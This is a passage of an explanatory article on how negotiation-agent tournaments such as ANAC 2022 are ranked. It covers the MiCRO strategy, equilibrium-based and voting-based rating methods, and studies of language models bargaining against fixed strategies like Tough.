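The first and third terms are the same for everyone. If there were no interactions, the agents would rank in order of a(i) in every possible pool. A pool full of hardliners would then lower all the scores equally without changing the order.

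In one track of the ANAC 2022 supply-chain league, Aydoğan and colleagues ran the final both with and without two winning agents from 2021, which turned out to be the weakest in the field. Removing them raised the profits of all eight remaining agents but did not change their ranking.

That was not true of the two small pools above. With self-play included, SmartAgent still wins the first pool, with 0.736 to AgentFish's 0.619. In the second pool, AgentFish wins with 0.579 and SmartAgent comes last with 0.419, so the reversal must come from the interactions.

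Across all 361 entries in the table, the equation attributes just under 10 percent of the variation to differences between agents, about 65 percent to differences between opponents, and the remaining quarter to interactions. An agent's result is therefore much easier to predict from its opponent's identity than from its own.

The tournament ranking still means something, because an agent's score averages over many opponents and its good and bad matchups partly cancel out. They cancel less in small groups, which is why unlikely winners turn up there.

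Separating an interaction from random noise requires measuring each pair more than once, as Kenny notes in *Mathematics of the SRM*. Each pair here negotiated 2,500 times, so noise is a very small part of the total. Kenny also notes that the model treats participants as a sample from a larger population. Competition entrants are not such a sample, so a different set of entrants could produce quite different percentages.

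*On the Relative Importance of Individual-Level Characteristics and Dyadic Interaction Effects* (2018) provides some similar evidence from people, using an experiment with twins. People remember earlier negotiations, so researchers can't have the same two people bargain repeatedly from a fresh start. Instead, participants negotiated with a series of partners while their twins negotiated with those partners' twins. The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For people's subjective impressions of the negotiation, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairing.

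### What happens when agents never meet themselves

Leaving out self-play, as the 2022 competition did, can change the ranking even without interactions. Every agent faces all the agents in the pool except itself, so no two agents face quite the same opponents. With n agents in the pool and no interactions, the order depends on

a(i) − b(i) / (n − 1).

An agent with a high b(i) leaves a lot of utility to its opponents. All its rivals benefit from meeting it, but it can't benefit in the same way because agents never meet copies of themselves. This rule helps hardliners, as it helped HardHeaded in 2011.

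AgentFish and SmartAgent show how large this effect can be. AgentFish's agent effect is better, at −0.048 compared with −0.115 for SmartAgent. The opponent effects are +0.256 for AgentFish and −0.294 for SmartAgent. If there were no interactions, AgentFish would rank higher in every pool with self-play. Without self-play, SmartAgent would rank higher in every pool of nine or fewer agents, and AgentFish in every pool of ten or more.

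In the full tournament, each opponent counts for only one eighteenth of an agent's score, so leaving out self-play mattered little. If self-play had been included, ChargingBoul would still have come first. LuckyAgent2022 would have dropped from second to fourth, but only because the agents around it had almost identical scores. The effect is much larger in small pools. In the four-agent example, including self-play moves MiCRO from last place to second, because two copies of MiCRO get 0.820 each. SmartAgent drops from second to last, because two copies of it get only 0.219.

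Psychology studies of this kind often have the same gap because they leave out people's ratings of themselves. Loncke and colleagues give a correction that estimates each agent effect from three averages: what the agent gets, what its opponents get against it, and what everyone gets. In the three-agent pool, the correction cuts SmartAgent's lead over Agent007 from 0.316 to 0.163, while including actual self-play results cuts it to 0.020. The correction assumes that an agent's results against itself follow from its results against others, but SmartAgent does much worse against itself than the other results in that pool would suggest.

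Whether to count self-play depends on what the score is for. If many people used the same agent, it would often meet copies of itself, so a tournament without self-play would overrate agents that bargain badly with copies of themselves. If the agent would only meet other programs, leaving self-play out is reasonable. In either case, a generous agent can score low without being bad at bargaining.

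### Memory, repetition and different scenarios

The entrants' ability to remember past opponents also affected the ranking. Eleven of the 19 agents used it to change their behaviour between sessions. Renting ran another tournament in which the software erased all saved files after every session, so agents met each opponent as if for the first time. This is the closest the study comes to testing agents against unseen opponents.

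ChargingBoul came first both with and without memory. DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner of both prizes, came third with memory and 17th without it. It normally tracks how picky it can be with each opponent, and accepts a wider range of offers after sessions that went badly. SmartAgent did better without memory, coming eighth instead of last. Tjaronchery10Agent starts as a hardliner and softens only if three sessions with an opponent have gone badly. Without memory it never softened, and it came last.

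Even the eight agents that never learned between sessions got different scores when memory was allowed, because their opponents behaved differently. MiCRO rose from 14th place to 10th, and AgentFish fell from 12th to 16th. These changes in rank are partly due to other agents moving past them, but their own utilities changed as well.

Renting concludes that learning helped, since the top four agents in the main tournament all used it. But the evidence for individual agents is mixed, as three of those four were strong enough bargainers to make the top four without memory too. Renting suggests that future competitions could score agents on single encounters, because some of the 2022 agents may have become dependent on learning.

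The competition also ranked the agents after only fifty meetings, while they were still adapting to each other. In a longer tournament of 1,000 rounds and 342,000 negotiations, scores changed most during the first 400 rounds. Later changes were small but still altered the ranking. AgentFO2 in particular got worse as it gained experience.

The scenarios mattered too. Renting sorted them by opposition, a measure of how far the two parties are from both getting everything they want. It takes the deal on the Pareto frontier that gives the two parties the most nearly equal utilities, u(A) and u(B), and calculates

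opposition = √[(1 − u(A))² + (1 − u(B))²].

In Anna and Bart's fruit basket example, the even deal gives each of them 0.75, so the opposition is 0.354. The example would fall in the most competitive third of the 2022 scenarios, those with opposition above 0.325. In that third, agents reached a deal 68 percent of the time and averaged 0.471. In the least competitive third, with opposition below 0.20, they reached a deal 93 percent of the time and averaged 0.814.

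DreamTeam109Agent came first in the high-opposition scenarios and seventh in the low-opposition ones. Its overall rank therefore depended on the mix of high- and low-opposition scenarios that the random generator produced, as well as on which agents entered.

### Doesn't every benchmark depend on its test set?

Rankings can also depend on the choice of test outside negotiation. For example, a different set of exam questions can change which student comes first. Renting accepts that results depend on the entrants in any AI competition, but argues that the problem is greater when agents compete against each other, because one new agent changes the scores of all the others.

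Adding an agent to a negotiation tournament can change the order of the existing entrants, because each agent's score depends on its opponents. In an image recognition benchmark, a new program doesn't affect how many images the others classify correctly, so their order stays the same. When SmartAgent and AgentFish are the only entrants in the tournament, SmartAgent wins by 0.994 to 0.438. If MiCRO and ProcrastinAgent join, AgentFish finishes ahead of SmartAgent, even though the results between those two stay the same.

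Organisers could stop entrants from affecting each other's scores by testing them all against the same fixed panel of opponents. This would also make results from different years easier to compare. However, the ranking would still depend on which agents were on the panel, so using a fixed panel is no reason to trust the ranking to hold against different kinds of opponents.

Many competitions also divide entrants into groups and send the best from each to a final. Renting points out that an arbitrary division can then influence who gets through. The same problem affects research outside competitions. Researchers commonly take the best agents from past editions of ANAC, build an agent that beats them on average, and add it to the set for the next researcher to beat. Renting argues that adding a strong agent changes the set without necessarily improving it, and that the new agent may just be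 specialised for those opponents. In one of the formal propositions that accompany the thesis, Renting goes further and states that ranking agents by average utility limits progress in the field.

Later tests of ChargingBoul gave very different results. Shymanski reports that ChargingBoul came tenth, with an average of 0.62, when the developers of another agent, ANOTO, tested it alongside leading agents from the literature and past competitions. Renting and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent that did well against a few simple opponents but struggled against agents from the 2022 competition. ChargingBoul averaged about 0.96 against this agent, more than any other agent in the test.

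## ANL 2022: the same results under other ranking rules

MiCRO came tenth of 19 when Renting ranked the 2022 agents by average utility, but first when Renting used the same payoff table to work out which agent people would choose to negotiate for them. An average treats every entrant as an equally likely opponent. People who could choose their agent would presumably avoid the bad ones, so an agent would mostly face good opponents, and MiCRO does much better against those.

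### How MiCRO bargains

The name stands for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. Dave de Jonge introduced the strategy in 2022 to check whether ANAC's scenarios were too easy. It doesn't model its opponent, learns nothing between sessions and has no settings to tune. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe its steps:

1. Before the session, MiCRO lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself.
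2. On each turn, it counts the different offers it has made (m) and the different offers it has received (n).
3. If m is no larger than n, it gets ready to propose the next deal on its list. If m is larger, it gets ready to repeat one of its earlier offers, picked at random.
4. It accepts the opponent's latest offer if that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose. Otherwise it makes its own offer.
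5. It never proposes or accepts a deal worth less than its reservation value.

Suppose Anna and Bart both use MiCRO to divide their basket, and all the fruit of one kind must go to the same person. Each starts by asking for everything. Anna then offers Bart the bananas, which gives her 0.9 and him 0.6. Bart refuses because the next deal on his own list is worth 0.9 to him, and he offers her the cherries, worth 0.6 to her. She refuses too, because her next deal is worth 0.7. Each makes one more offer, which the other refuses. Anna then offers the fourth deal on her list, in which she keeps the cherries and Bart gets the rest. Bart accepts because this deal is worth 0.9 to him and his own next offer would be worth only 0.6.

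This deal has a social welfare of 1.50, the highest possible for this basket, although neither agent tried to work out what the other wanted. According to Renting, two MiCRO agents always reach a deal on the Pareto frontier. But the split can depend on who goes first. If Bart had opened, Anna would have ended up with 0.9 and Bart with 0.6.

If Bart keeps demanding the whole basket, n stays at 1, so Anna makes two different offers and then repeats them until time runs out.

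### Choosing an agent to negotiate for you

In Renting's meta-game, two people each pick one of the 19 agents, and each gets the utility the payoff table gives for that pair. The table includes self-play because both people might pick the same agent. Five of the agents are enough to follow most of the argument. Each number is the average utility of the agent on the left.

| | against ChargingBoul | against SuperAgent | against MiCRO | against AgentFish | against SmartAgent | Average of the five |
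|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.764 | 0.943 | 0.427 | 0.725 |
| SuperAgent | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.966 | 0.402 | 0.712 |
| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.657 | 0.820 | 0.875 | 0.206 | 0.676 |
| AgentFish | 0.540 | 0.509 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.595 |
| SmartAgent | 0.556 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.994 | 0.219 | 0.488 |

Two copies of an agent a form an empirical Nash equilibrium if no other agent does better against a than a does:

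U(a, a) ≥ U(b, a) for every agent b.

The scores in a's column show whether this holds. Against MiCRO, another MiCRO gets 0.820 and the next best of the 19 agents, ChargingBoul, gets 0.764, so someone whose counterpart has picked MiCRO does best by picking it too. SuperAgent also passes, with 0.767 against itself, while the next best agent against it, DreamTeam109Agent, gets 0.744. Both results are statistically significant, and no other agent passes. ChargingBoul, the tournament winner, narrowly fails because it gets 0.809 against itself, while MiCRO gets 0.822 against it.

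There are also mixed equilibria, in which people choose at random between agents. Renting found 21, all with lower payoffs than the two pure ones. In the best of them, each person picks SuperAgent 66 percent of the time and MiCRO 34 percent. Against someone who does this,

SuperAgent gets 0.66 × 0.767 + 0.34 × 0.607 = 0.713,

MiCRO gets 0.66 × 0.657 + 0.34 × 0.820 = 0.712.

With unrounded probabilities the two are equal, so neither is a better choice. ChargingBoul would get 0.711, which is close enough that measurement error could affect whether this is an equilibrium. It is also a poor outcome, since both people would do better by settling on either agent.

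Renting prefers the MiCRO equilibrium because both sides score higher in it. MiCRO is also the safer choice for someone who knows the opponent will pick either MiCRO or SuperAgent, but not which. If the two are equally likely, MiCRO scores 0.739 on average and SuperAgent scores 0.687.

But people might not reach the MiCRO equilibrium by trial and error. Suppose they take turns switching to whichever agent does best against the other person's current agent. Starting from each of the 19 agents, they end up at SuperAgent 14 times and at MiCRO five times. A few of the steps depend on very small differences, but SuperAgent is clearly the more common result. The equilibrium test also assumes that both people know the payoff table and choose perfectly, and Renting accepts that this assumption may be too strong.

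### Strong opponents and stubborn ones

Renting explains MiCRO's two placings by saying that it does well against competitive opponents and less well against weaker ones. The payoff table supports this explanation. Against the ten highest-ranked agents, including itself, MiCRO averages 0.767 and ChargingBoul 0.766. Against the other nine, MiCRO averages 0.519 and ChargingBoul 0.716, so the whole gap between ChargingBoul in first place and MiCRO in tenth comes from the lower-ranked opponents.

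Renting suggests that MiCRO fails to exploit these opponents, fails to reach deals with them, or both. Failed deals seem to matter more. MiCRO gets 0.875 against the soft AgentFish, where ChargingBoul gets 0.943, so it does miss a chance to take more. But its worst results are against SmartAgent, ProcrastinAgent, Tjaronchery10Agent and BIUagent, the four agents with the lowest agreement rates. It averages 0.257 against them, while ChargingBoul averages 0.525. These four are "weak" only in that they finished low. They are stubborn, and MiCRO stops making new offers when they do.

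So MiCRO's tenth place depends on how many stubborn agents entered, while its place in the equilibrium analysis assumes that nobody would use them.

The later record is similar. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that MiCRO came second of 15 in the 2023 competition. They put it ninth in 2022, probably because they used the original results, from before LuckyAgent2022 was repaired. They also built a version for three-party negotiations, which makes a new offer only if both opponents have made at least as many new offers as it has. If it matched the more generous opponent instead, two copies could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party waited for a good deal.

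This version of MiCRO faced three former ANAC winners in every possible trio, on ten scenarios from 2015. MiCRO had the highest average score, 0.814, but its lead over AgreeableAgent2018, which scored 0.805, may not be significant. PonPoko scored 0.796 and Atlas3 scored 0.758. Three copies of MiCRO formed an equilibrium, scoring 0.837 each, and so did three copies of PonPoko, scoring 0.746 each. The PonPoko equilibrium is fragile, because a player who switched to MiCRO would lose less than 0.003. All three opponents were at least seven years old, so the test provides little evidence about newer designs.

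### Removing the weakest agent, one at a time

Sequential elimination falls between averaging, which counts every opponent equally, and the equilibrium test, which counts only a copy of the agent itself. It ranks the agents by average utility, removes the lowest, recalculates the averages without it, and repeats until one agent is left, which is ranked first. The idea is that people will stop using bad agents, but an agent could still face any of those that remain.

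SmartAgent has the lowest average in the five-agent table, so it is eliminated first. ChargingBoul still leads the remaining four with 0.800, ahead of MiCRO with 0.794 and SuperAgent with 0.789. AgentFish is last with 0.634 and is eliminated next. MiCRO then leads with 0.766, followed by ChargingBoul with 0.752 and SuperAgent with 0.730. After SuperAgent is eliminated, MiCRO beats ChargingBoul by 0.821 to 0.787.

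The same procedure applied to all 19 agents also ranks MiCRO first, followed by ChargingBoul, SuperAgent and DreamTeam109Agent. MiCRO starts tenth and takes the lead only when five agents remain.

That result holds under some changes to the tournament but not others. In the five-agent example, MiCRO still wins without self-play, although AgentFish then goes out before SmartAgent. If someone enters a second copy of SuperAgent, though, ChargingBoul goes out third and SuperAgent beats MiCRO by 0.714 to 0.711. With a third copy, MiCRO goes out third and SuperAgent beats ChargingBoul by 0.779 to 0.715.

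Plain averages have the same weakness. Adding a second copy of SuperAgent would put SuperAgent ahead of ChargingBoul, by 0.721 to 0.719, because it does well against itself. Near-copies are plausible when so many entrants come from the same few institutions. A copy doesn't affect the equilibrium test, because it adds no new option to choose from.

### Elo ratings

Renting looked for a method that would rank all the agents without these problems, and found none convincing. The best-known candidate was the Elo rating, which gives each agent a single number. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, a paper from 2019, gives the formula for the predicted chance that a beats b:

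P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

In Elo, equal ratings predict an even contest, and a lead of 1 predicts a 73 percent chance of winning. This assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if agent A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where all three strategies get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest in matches whose winner is certain.

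Copies of a strategy also distort it. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) points out that a rock player's Elo rises if more scissors players enter. Average scores show why. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and each strategy also meets itself, everyone averages 0 when there is one player of each kind. Adding a second scissors player raises rock to +0.25 and lowers paper to −0.25, though nobody has changed how they play.

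A more basic problem is that a negotiation has no defined winner. If the winner is the side with more utility, MiCRO beats its opponent on average in all 18 of its pairings, as one might expect of an agent that matches concessions so strictly. SmartAgent does so in 17 of 18, though some of the margins are tiny, so a table of head-to-head wins would put it second, even though it came last on individual utility. When there is no deal, both sides get nothing and the result is a draw, so a hardliner isn't penalized for rejecting a deal that would have left it better off.

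### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging, which handles both cycles and copies. It finds an equilibrium of the meta-game and scores each agent by its expected result against the equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gets a weight of one third. If a second scissors player enters, the two scissors players share that third and every score stays at 0.

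The method applies only to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Negotiations aren't zero-sum, which was one of Renting's reasons for rejecting the method. One could make the payoff table zero-sum by subtracting the opponent's utility from the agent's own. Since MiCRO gets more than each of its opponents, the equilibrium would then consist entirely of MiCRO, and every other agent's score would depend on how far it fell behind MiCRO.

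ProcrastinAgent would come third, because it gets 0.085 against MiCRO and MiCRO gets 0.104, a gap of only 0.019. ChargingBoul would come eighth, because it gets 0.764 and MiCRO gets 0.822, a gap of 0.058. The ranking would place an agent that almost never reaches a deal with MiCRO above one that regularly reaches good ones.

This is an extreme case of a problem that Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. They found that Nash averaging over a set of tasks can rank agents on just a few of them and ignore the rest of the data. They also note that ignoring copies of a task has a drawback, because including a task several times is one way to show that it matters more. Likewise, if an agent will meet ten hardliners for every conceder, an evaluator would want all ten to count.

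### Voting, alpha-rank and correlated equilibria

Lanctot and colleagues proposed treating evaluation as an election. One could turn each column of a payoff table into a ballot that ranks the agents by how well they do against that column's opponent. On the five-agent table, SuperAgent beats each of the others on a majority of ballots, including ChargingBoul by three to two.

ChargingBoul wins on averages, MiCRO on sequential elimination and SuperAgent on votes, all from the same 25 numbers. SuperAgent beats ChargingBoul by three ballots to two, but one of SuperAgent's ballots rests on a difference of 0.007 (0.816 to 0.809) and counts as much as one of ChargingBoul's that rests on a difference of 0.157. Renting rejected voting because it uses only the order of the results, while the payoff table also shows the size of the differences.

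*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes Ranked Pairs, one of the voting rules designed so that copies of a candidate don't change who wins an ordinary election. In a negotiation tournament, however, every candidate is also an opponent, so each copy adds a ballot. With two extra copies of MiCRO in the five-agent example, three identical ballots favour MiCRO, and it replaces SuperAgent as the winner.

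Alpha-rank does work for games that aren't zero-sum. It models a population of users who occasionally try a different agent, which then spreads or dies out depending on its payoffs. An agent's rating is its long-run share of the population. The parameter α controls how strongly differences in payoff affect which agents spread, and Renting found the ranking too sensitive to it. Copies are a problem here too, because the shares have to add up to 1, so two identical agents must divide a share that one alone would have kept.

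Renting thought that the method in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) came closest to what was needed. It uses a correlated equilibrium, in which an outside device draws a pair of agents at random and privately recommends one to each person. The device is set up so that nobody gains by ignoring its recommendation. For example, it could toss a coin and recommend MiCRO to both people on heads and SuperAgent to both on tails. They would average 0.794, compared with 0.712 when they choose independently in the mixed equilibrium. An agent's rating is its expected utility against the opponents the device pairs it with.

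Renting objected that negotiators may have no such device. This objection is fair for a one-off choice between strangers, but weaker if the same people choose agents repeatedly. Marris and colleagues note that some common learning methods lead on average to a broader type of correlated equilibrium without any device. Copies remain a problem because an extra copy can change which equilibrium the method selects.

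### Newer ratings that ignore copies

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, solved the problem of copies for games that aren't zero-sum. Their method also starts from a recommending device. It rates each agent by what a person would gain, on average, by always using that agent instead of following the recommendations:

rating(a) = utility from always using a − utility from following the device.

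In equilibrium, the gain from deviating is never above 0. The method finds the device that minimizes the largest gain from deviating, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats for the remaining agents. An exact copy of an agent offers the same deviation as the original, so it gets the same rating and leaves all the others unchanged.

When the choice is limited to MiCRO, SuperAgent and ChargingBoul, the best device tells both people to use MiCRO 34 percent of the time and SuperAgent 66 percent. Someone who always used MiCRO would lose 0.110 whenever the other person had SuperAgent, or 0.073 on average. Someone who always used SuperAgent would lose 0.213 whenever the other person had MiCRO, which also averages 0.073. Someone who always used ChargingBoul would lose effectively the same amount, 0.074 on average.

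Marris and colleagues consider such ties a strength. On an 18-task benchmark of language models, their method put four models in joint first place, each good at different things. There may well be no single best negotiator among these three, but a tie is less useful to organisers who have to award a first prize.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) offers a version based on ordinary Nash equilibria, which would avoid Renting's objection to the device. A standard method for choosing among several equilibria starts by giving every option equal weight and gradually moves towards best replies. Copies distort the starting point. If one of two distinct agents appears four times, it starts with 80 percent of the weight. Liu and colleagues correct for this by spreading the starting weight evenly over distinct options.

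They also simulated what happens when developers keep submitting whichever model gets the highest rating. Under Elo, the models came to specialise in skills over-represented in the test questions, while under the equilibrium ratings they stayed more varied. This supports Renting's worry that designers who keep building agents to beat the same benchmark set end up with specialists.

These methods address Renting's objections about copies and zero-sum games. The ranking still depends on who enters, because a new and different agent can change the equilibrium. If MiCRO had not entered in 2022, SuperAgent would have been the only agent to pass the equilibrium test. Near-copies can also reduce accuracy in practice. When *Active Evaluation of General Agents* added eight of them to a simulated set of eight agents, errors in ranking the original eight generally increased across the methods it compared.

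### Generous agents under these rules

A rating based on an equilibrium can depend on very few opponents. If everyone uses MiCRO, an agent's rating depends only on how it does against MiCRO, and AgentFish comes fourth of 19. If everyone uses SuperAgent, AgentFish comes 17th. AgentFish is equally generous in both cases, but it gets 0.715 against MiCRO, which matches its concessions, and 0.509 against SuperAgent.

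None of these rules rewards cooperation as such, because they are all based on each agent's own utility. Two copies of AgentFish get 0.772 each, about the same as two copies of SuperAgent. But AgentFish fails the equilibrium test that SuperAgent passes, because a player who switched to ProcrastinAgent would get 1.000 against AgentFish. The test measures resistance to exploitation, which a cooperative agent may or may not have. Agent007, which had the highest social welfare in the tournament, drops from eighth on individual utility to eleventh under sequential elimination.

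Two copies of MiCRO have a social welfare of 1.640, within a few thousandths of the highest for any pair in the table. But MiCRO doesn't aim for joint gains, and how many it finds depends on the scenario. Renting found that in about a third of the 2022 scenarios, two MiCRO agents would reach a deal with the highest possible social welfare. He could not explain why randomly generated scenarios suited MiCRO so well, or say whether real negotiations would. Against the full field, MiCRO reached a deal in only 71 percent of its sessions.

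Renting concludes that there is probably no single best measure of negotiating agents, and suggests starting from a particular use, such as scheduling meetings, where it is clearer what the agents should achieve. One option is to design agents to maximise social welfare, but Renting warns that others could exploit them.

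## The Michigan study: language models in a bargaining meta-game

In 2025, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues at the University of Michigan analyzed language models in roughly the way Renting had analyzed the ANAC agents. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, they had nine language-model variants bargain over how to divide a set of items that each party valued differently. The pool also contained simple hand-written strategies and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers estimated the meta-game, found its equilibria, and measured how competitive and how fair each agent was in equilibrium.

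OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best trade-off between welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. Models made fewer blatant mistakes when their prompts included more strategic guidance. All of these models are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking.

### The item-division game

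Michael Wellman, who co-wrote the study, had already used this method on trained bargaining programs. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) compared 14 such programs and three fixed strategies in a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players take turns proposing how to divide three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, set so that the whole pool is worth 10 to each. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

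Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. The first player values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. The second values the book at 1, the hats at nothing and each ball at 3. If the first takes the book and the hats and the second takes the balls, they get 10 and 9. Most pools leave less room for both to do well.

Li and Wellman ran two versions of the bargaining game. One allowed ten rounds and had no penalty for delay. The other allowed 30 rounds, but each round had a 12.5 percent chance of ending the game, and deals lost 6.5 percent of their value per round. Together, these two penalties cut a deal's expected value by about 18 percent with each round of delay.

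The same training method can produce agents with quite different habits, so Li and Wellman trained each program ten times. They then drew a million random resamples from these runs and recalculated the equilibrium for each, a technique called bootstrapping. Smithline and colleagues used it too. Bootstrapping estimates how much the results might change if the researchers repeated the experiment with the same agents, but not how they would change with different agents in the pool, which is the bigger worry when the next opponent is new.

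### Measuring competition and cooperation

Smithline and colleagues used three measures: regret, welfare and envy-freeness. An agent's regret is how much utility its user loses by not having picked the best agent for the situation:

regret(a) = best utility any agent gets against the equilibrium mix − utility a gets against it.

In the 2022 ANAC results, for example, if everyone else uses MiCRO, the best choice is also MiCRO, which scores 0.820. AgentFish scores 0.715, so its regret is 0.105. If everyone else uses SuperAgent, AgentFish's regret is 0.258. Low regret means an agent is competitive against the particular opponents it faces.

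A division is envy-free if neither party would rather have the other's share. When a pool is worth 10 to each player and they divide all of it, a player does not envy the other if its own share is worth at least 5 to it.

Envy-freeness is a fairly weak standard of fairness. When Anna tricks Bart into taking only the bananas, she gets 0.90 and he gets 0.60. He doesn't envy her, because by his own values her cherries and apples are worth only 0.40. Halving everything is also envy-free, although it wastes a third of the available value. A welfare measure would show this waste, but it wouldn't show that Anna had tricked Bart.

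Li and Wellman used a different measure of cooperation, the product of the two parties' average payoffs when an agent bargains with an equilibrium opponent. Each side's payoff can be roughly estimated from this product and the agent's regret. In equilibrium the product is about 44, so each side averages about 6.6. Subtracting an agent's regret from 6.6 gives its payoff, and dividing the product by that payoff gives the opponent's.

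| Agent | Agent / opponent, no cost of delay | Agent / opponent, costly delay |
|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 6.6 / 6.6 | 6.6 / 6.6 |
| FCP | 5.5 / 7.0 | 6.2 / 6.9 |
| Soft | 3.5 / 7.8 | 4.7 / 7.7 |
| Tough | 4.8 / 1.4 | 2.1 / 1.1 |

G-Search-R-NaD, which searches ahead before each move, had the lowest regret in both versions. Soft accepts any offer. FCP (Fictitious Co-Play) comes from a method that trains an agent to work with partners of varying skill. Other researchers had used that method to build agents that cooperate with people.

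When delay reduced payoffs, FCP and its opponent together got about as much as two equilibrium agents would, but FCP took the smaller share. It ranked third of 17 on the product and sixth on regret. When delay did not reduce payoffs, it ranked seventh on the product and 14th on regret. The training method's ranking therefore depends heavily on the rules, and in both versions FCP ranks lower on regret because it leaves more to the other side.

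### What Tough tests

In Li and Wellman's study, Tough never accepts an offer. It always proposes a deal that gives it the full 10, choosing at random if there are several. In the example above, Tough as the first player would demand the book and both hats, but would ask for a random number of balls because they are worth nothing to it. Its offers would be worth 0, 3, 6 or 9 to the second player, with equal probability. With plenty of rounds left and no penalty for delay, the second player should wait for a good offer and accept it.

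If Tough values all three kinds of goods, it demands everything in every round. The opponent gets nothing whatever it does, so its payoff in these sessions doesn't show how well it bargains. Opponents' payoffs differ only in sessions where Tough places no value on some of the goods. A language model could do badly in those sessions by arguing for an even split until time runs out, or by accepting a poor offer too early.

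Welfare and fairness also conflict in such sessions. Letting Tough have everything produces a total payoff of 10 but leaves the agent envious, while refusing leaves both with nothing and so creates no envy. The agent's own payoff is the same either way. When delay did not reduce payoffs, Tough averaged about 4.8 against equilibrium opponents and earned 10 from every deal, so those opponents must have accepted its terms in nearly half of all sessions. Whether that makes them cooperative depends on whether cooperation is measured by welfare or fairness.

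The weaknesses that Tough exposed in Gemini and Claude are therefore useful evidence of how those models handle a stubborn opponent, but little evidence of how willing they are to share. A pool of only language models might not have exposed these weaknesses at all, and Smithline and colleagues take this as a reason to include adversarial opponents in evaluations.

### Would the ranking change without the simple strategies?

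Under equilibrium scoring, removing an agent that nobody uses in equilibrium leaves that equilibrium and every other agent's regret unchanged. The removal may create additional equilibria, however, and a rule for choosing among them could then pick a different one. In Li and Wellman's game without costly delay, Tough, Soft and an agent that moved at random had regrets of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, so none of them was in the equilibrium, where agents have a regret of about 0.

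That needn't hold for language models, because Tough can be worth using if the other agents give in to it. Suppose two flexible models average 6 each against each other. Against Tough, a flexible model gets 1 and Tough gets 8, while two copies of Tough get nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, people choose Tough two thirds of the time and average 2.7. If the flexible models resisted more, so that Tough got only 5 against them, everyone choosing a flexible model would be an equilibrium, with an average of 6.

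In the first case, the equilibrium scores mostly measure how the models do against Tough, and removing Tough could change the models' ranking. In the second, removing Tough changes nothing. A weakness like the one in Gemini and Claude can therefore affect every other model's score if it is serious enough to bring Tough into the equilibrium.

Li and Wellman ranked their agents both by average score, which weights all opponents equally, and by regret, which uses equilibrium weights. The choice mattered more in the middle of the ranking than at the top. With costly delay, the same four programs led both lists. Without it, G-Search-IDPPO came third on averages but eighth on regret. G-Search scored 0.057 higher than G-Search-R-NaD on averages but ranked below it on regret, though the gap in regret was within the margin of error. An average lead of 0.057 across 16 opponents is equivalent to a lead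 of about 0.9 against just one of them, so a single weak opponent could account for it.

Li and Wellman prefer equilibrium weights, but add that an evaluator with reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure performance against those opponents instead. That exception could easily apply to language models. People choose a model for its price, or because their employer pays for it, and may never find out how well it bargains. A model that concedes too easily could therefore stay in use for years. If so, weighting opponents by how many people use them would predict performance better than either equal or equilibrium weights.

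### The prompt as part of the agent

An ANAC entrant is a finished program, but a language model needs a prompt, and the prompt affects how it bargains. The agent in the tournament is therefore the model and prompt together. Smithline and colleagues treat each agent as a meta-strategy, which turns a description of the bargaining problem into a way of negotiating. Li and Wellman note that researchers have some discretion over whether to count two settings of one algorithm as different entrants. The same is true of two prompts for one model. If one model enters with four prompts and another with one, the first gets four times the weight in every entrant's average.

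Even the style of a prompt can affect rankings. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran round-robin tournaments among six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, in Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. They wrote five prompts with the same rules but different styles: a gladiator fight, a technical system, a spiritual retreat, a friendly game night and a spy mission. The rankings differed considerably from prompt to prompt, and pairs of models often swapped places. Some of this variation was probably luck, since Xie and colleagues also report large differences between repeated runs of the same evaluation. Poker also isn't negotiation, but these results are a reason to test a bargaining ranking under several prompts before attributing it to the models.

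Xie and colleagues also built a system that improves prompts automatically. It tries prompts in games against the same model with its ordinary prompt, keeps the ones that win most reliably, and saves lessons from past games. They tested the resulting prompts against three other models not used in this process. GPT-4o-mini's win rate rose from 31 to 55 percent in a trading game and from 32 to 52 percent in a game about splitting two dollars. Telling the model to reason step by step instead gave lower win rates than the ordinary prompt, 28 percent in the trading game and 26 percent in the splitting game.

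These prompts helped against opponents the system had never faced, but they made GPT-4o-mini more competitive, not more cooperative. Xie and colleagues scored each game as a win, draw or loss. When two players split two dollars, one can get more only if the other gets less. In the trading game both can gain, but a win rate doesn't show whether they did.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison neutral either. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini's improved prompts and saved lessons to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which then did better in all three games they tried. Grok-4-Fast gained 23 points in the two-dollar game but lost 8 and 6 points in two card games it already played well. A shared prompt can favour the models that need its advice most.

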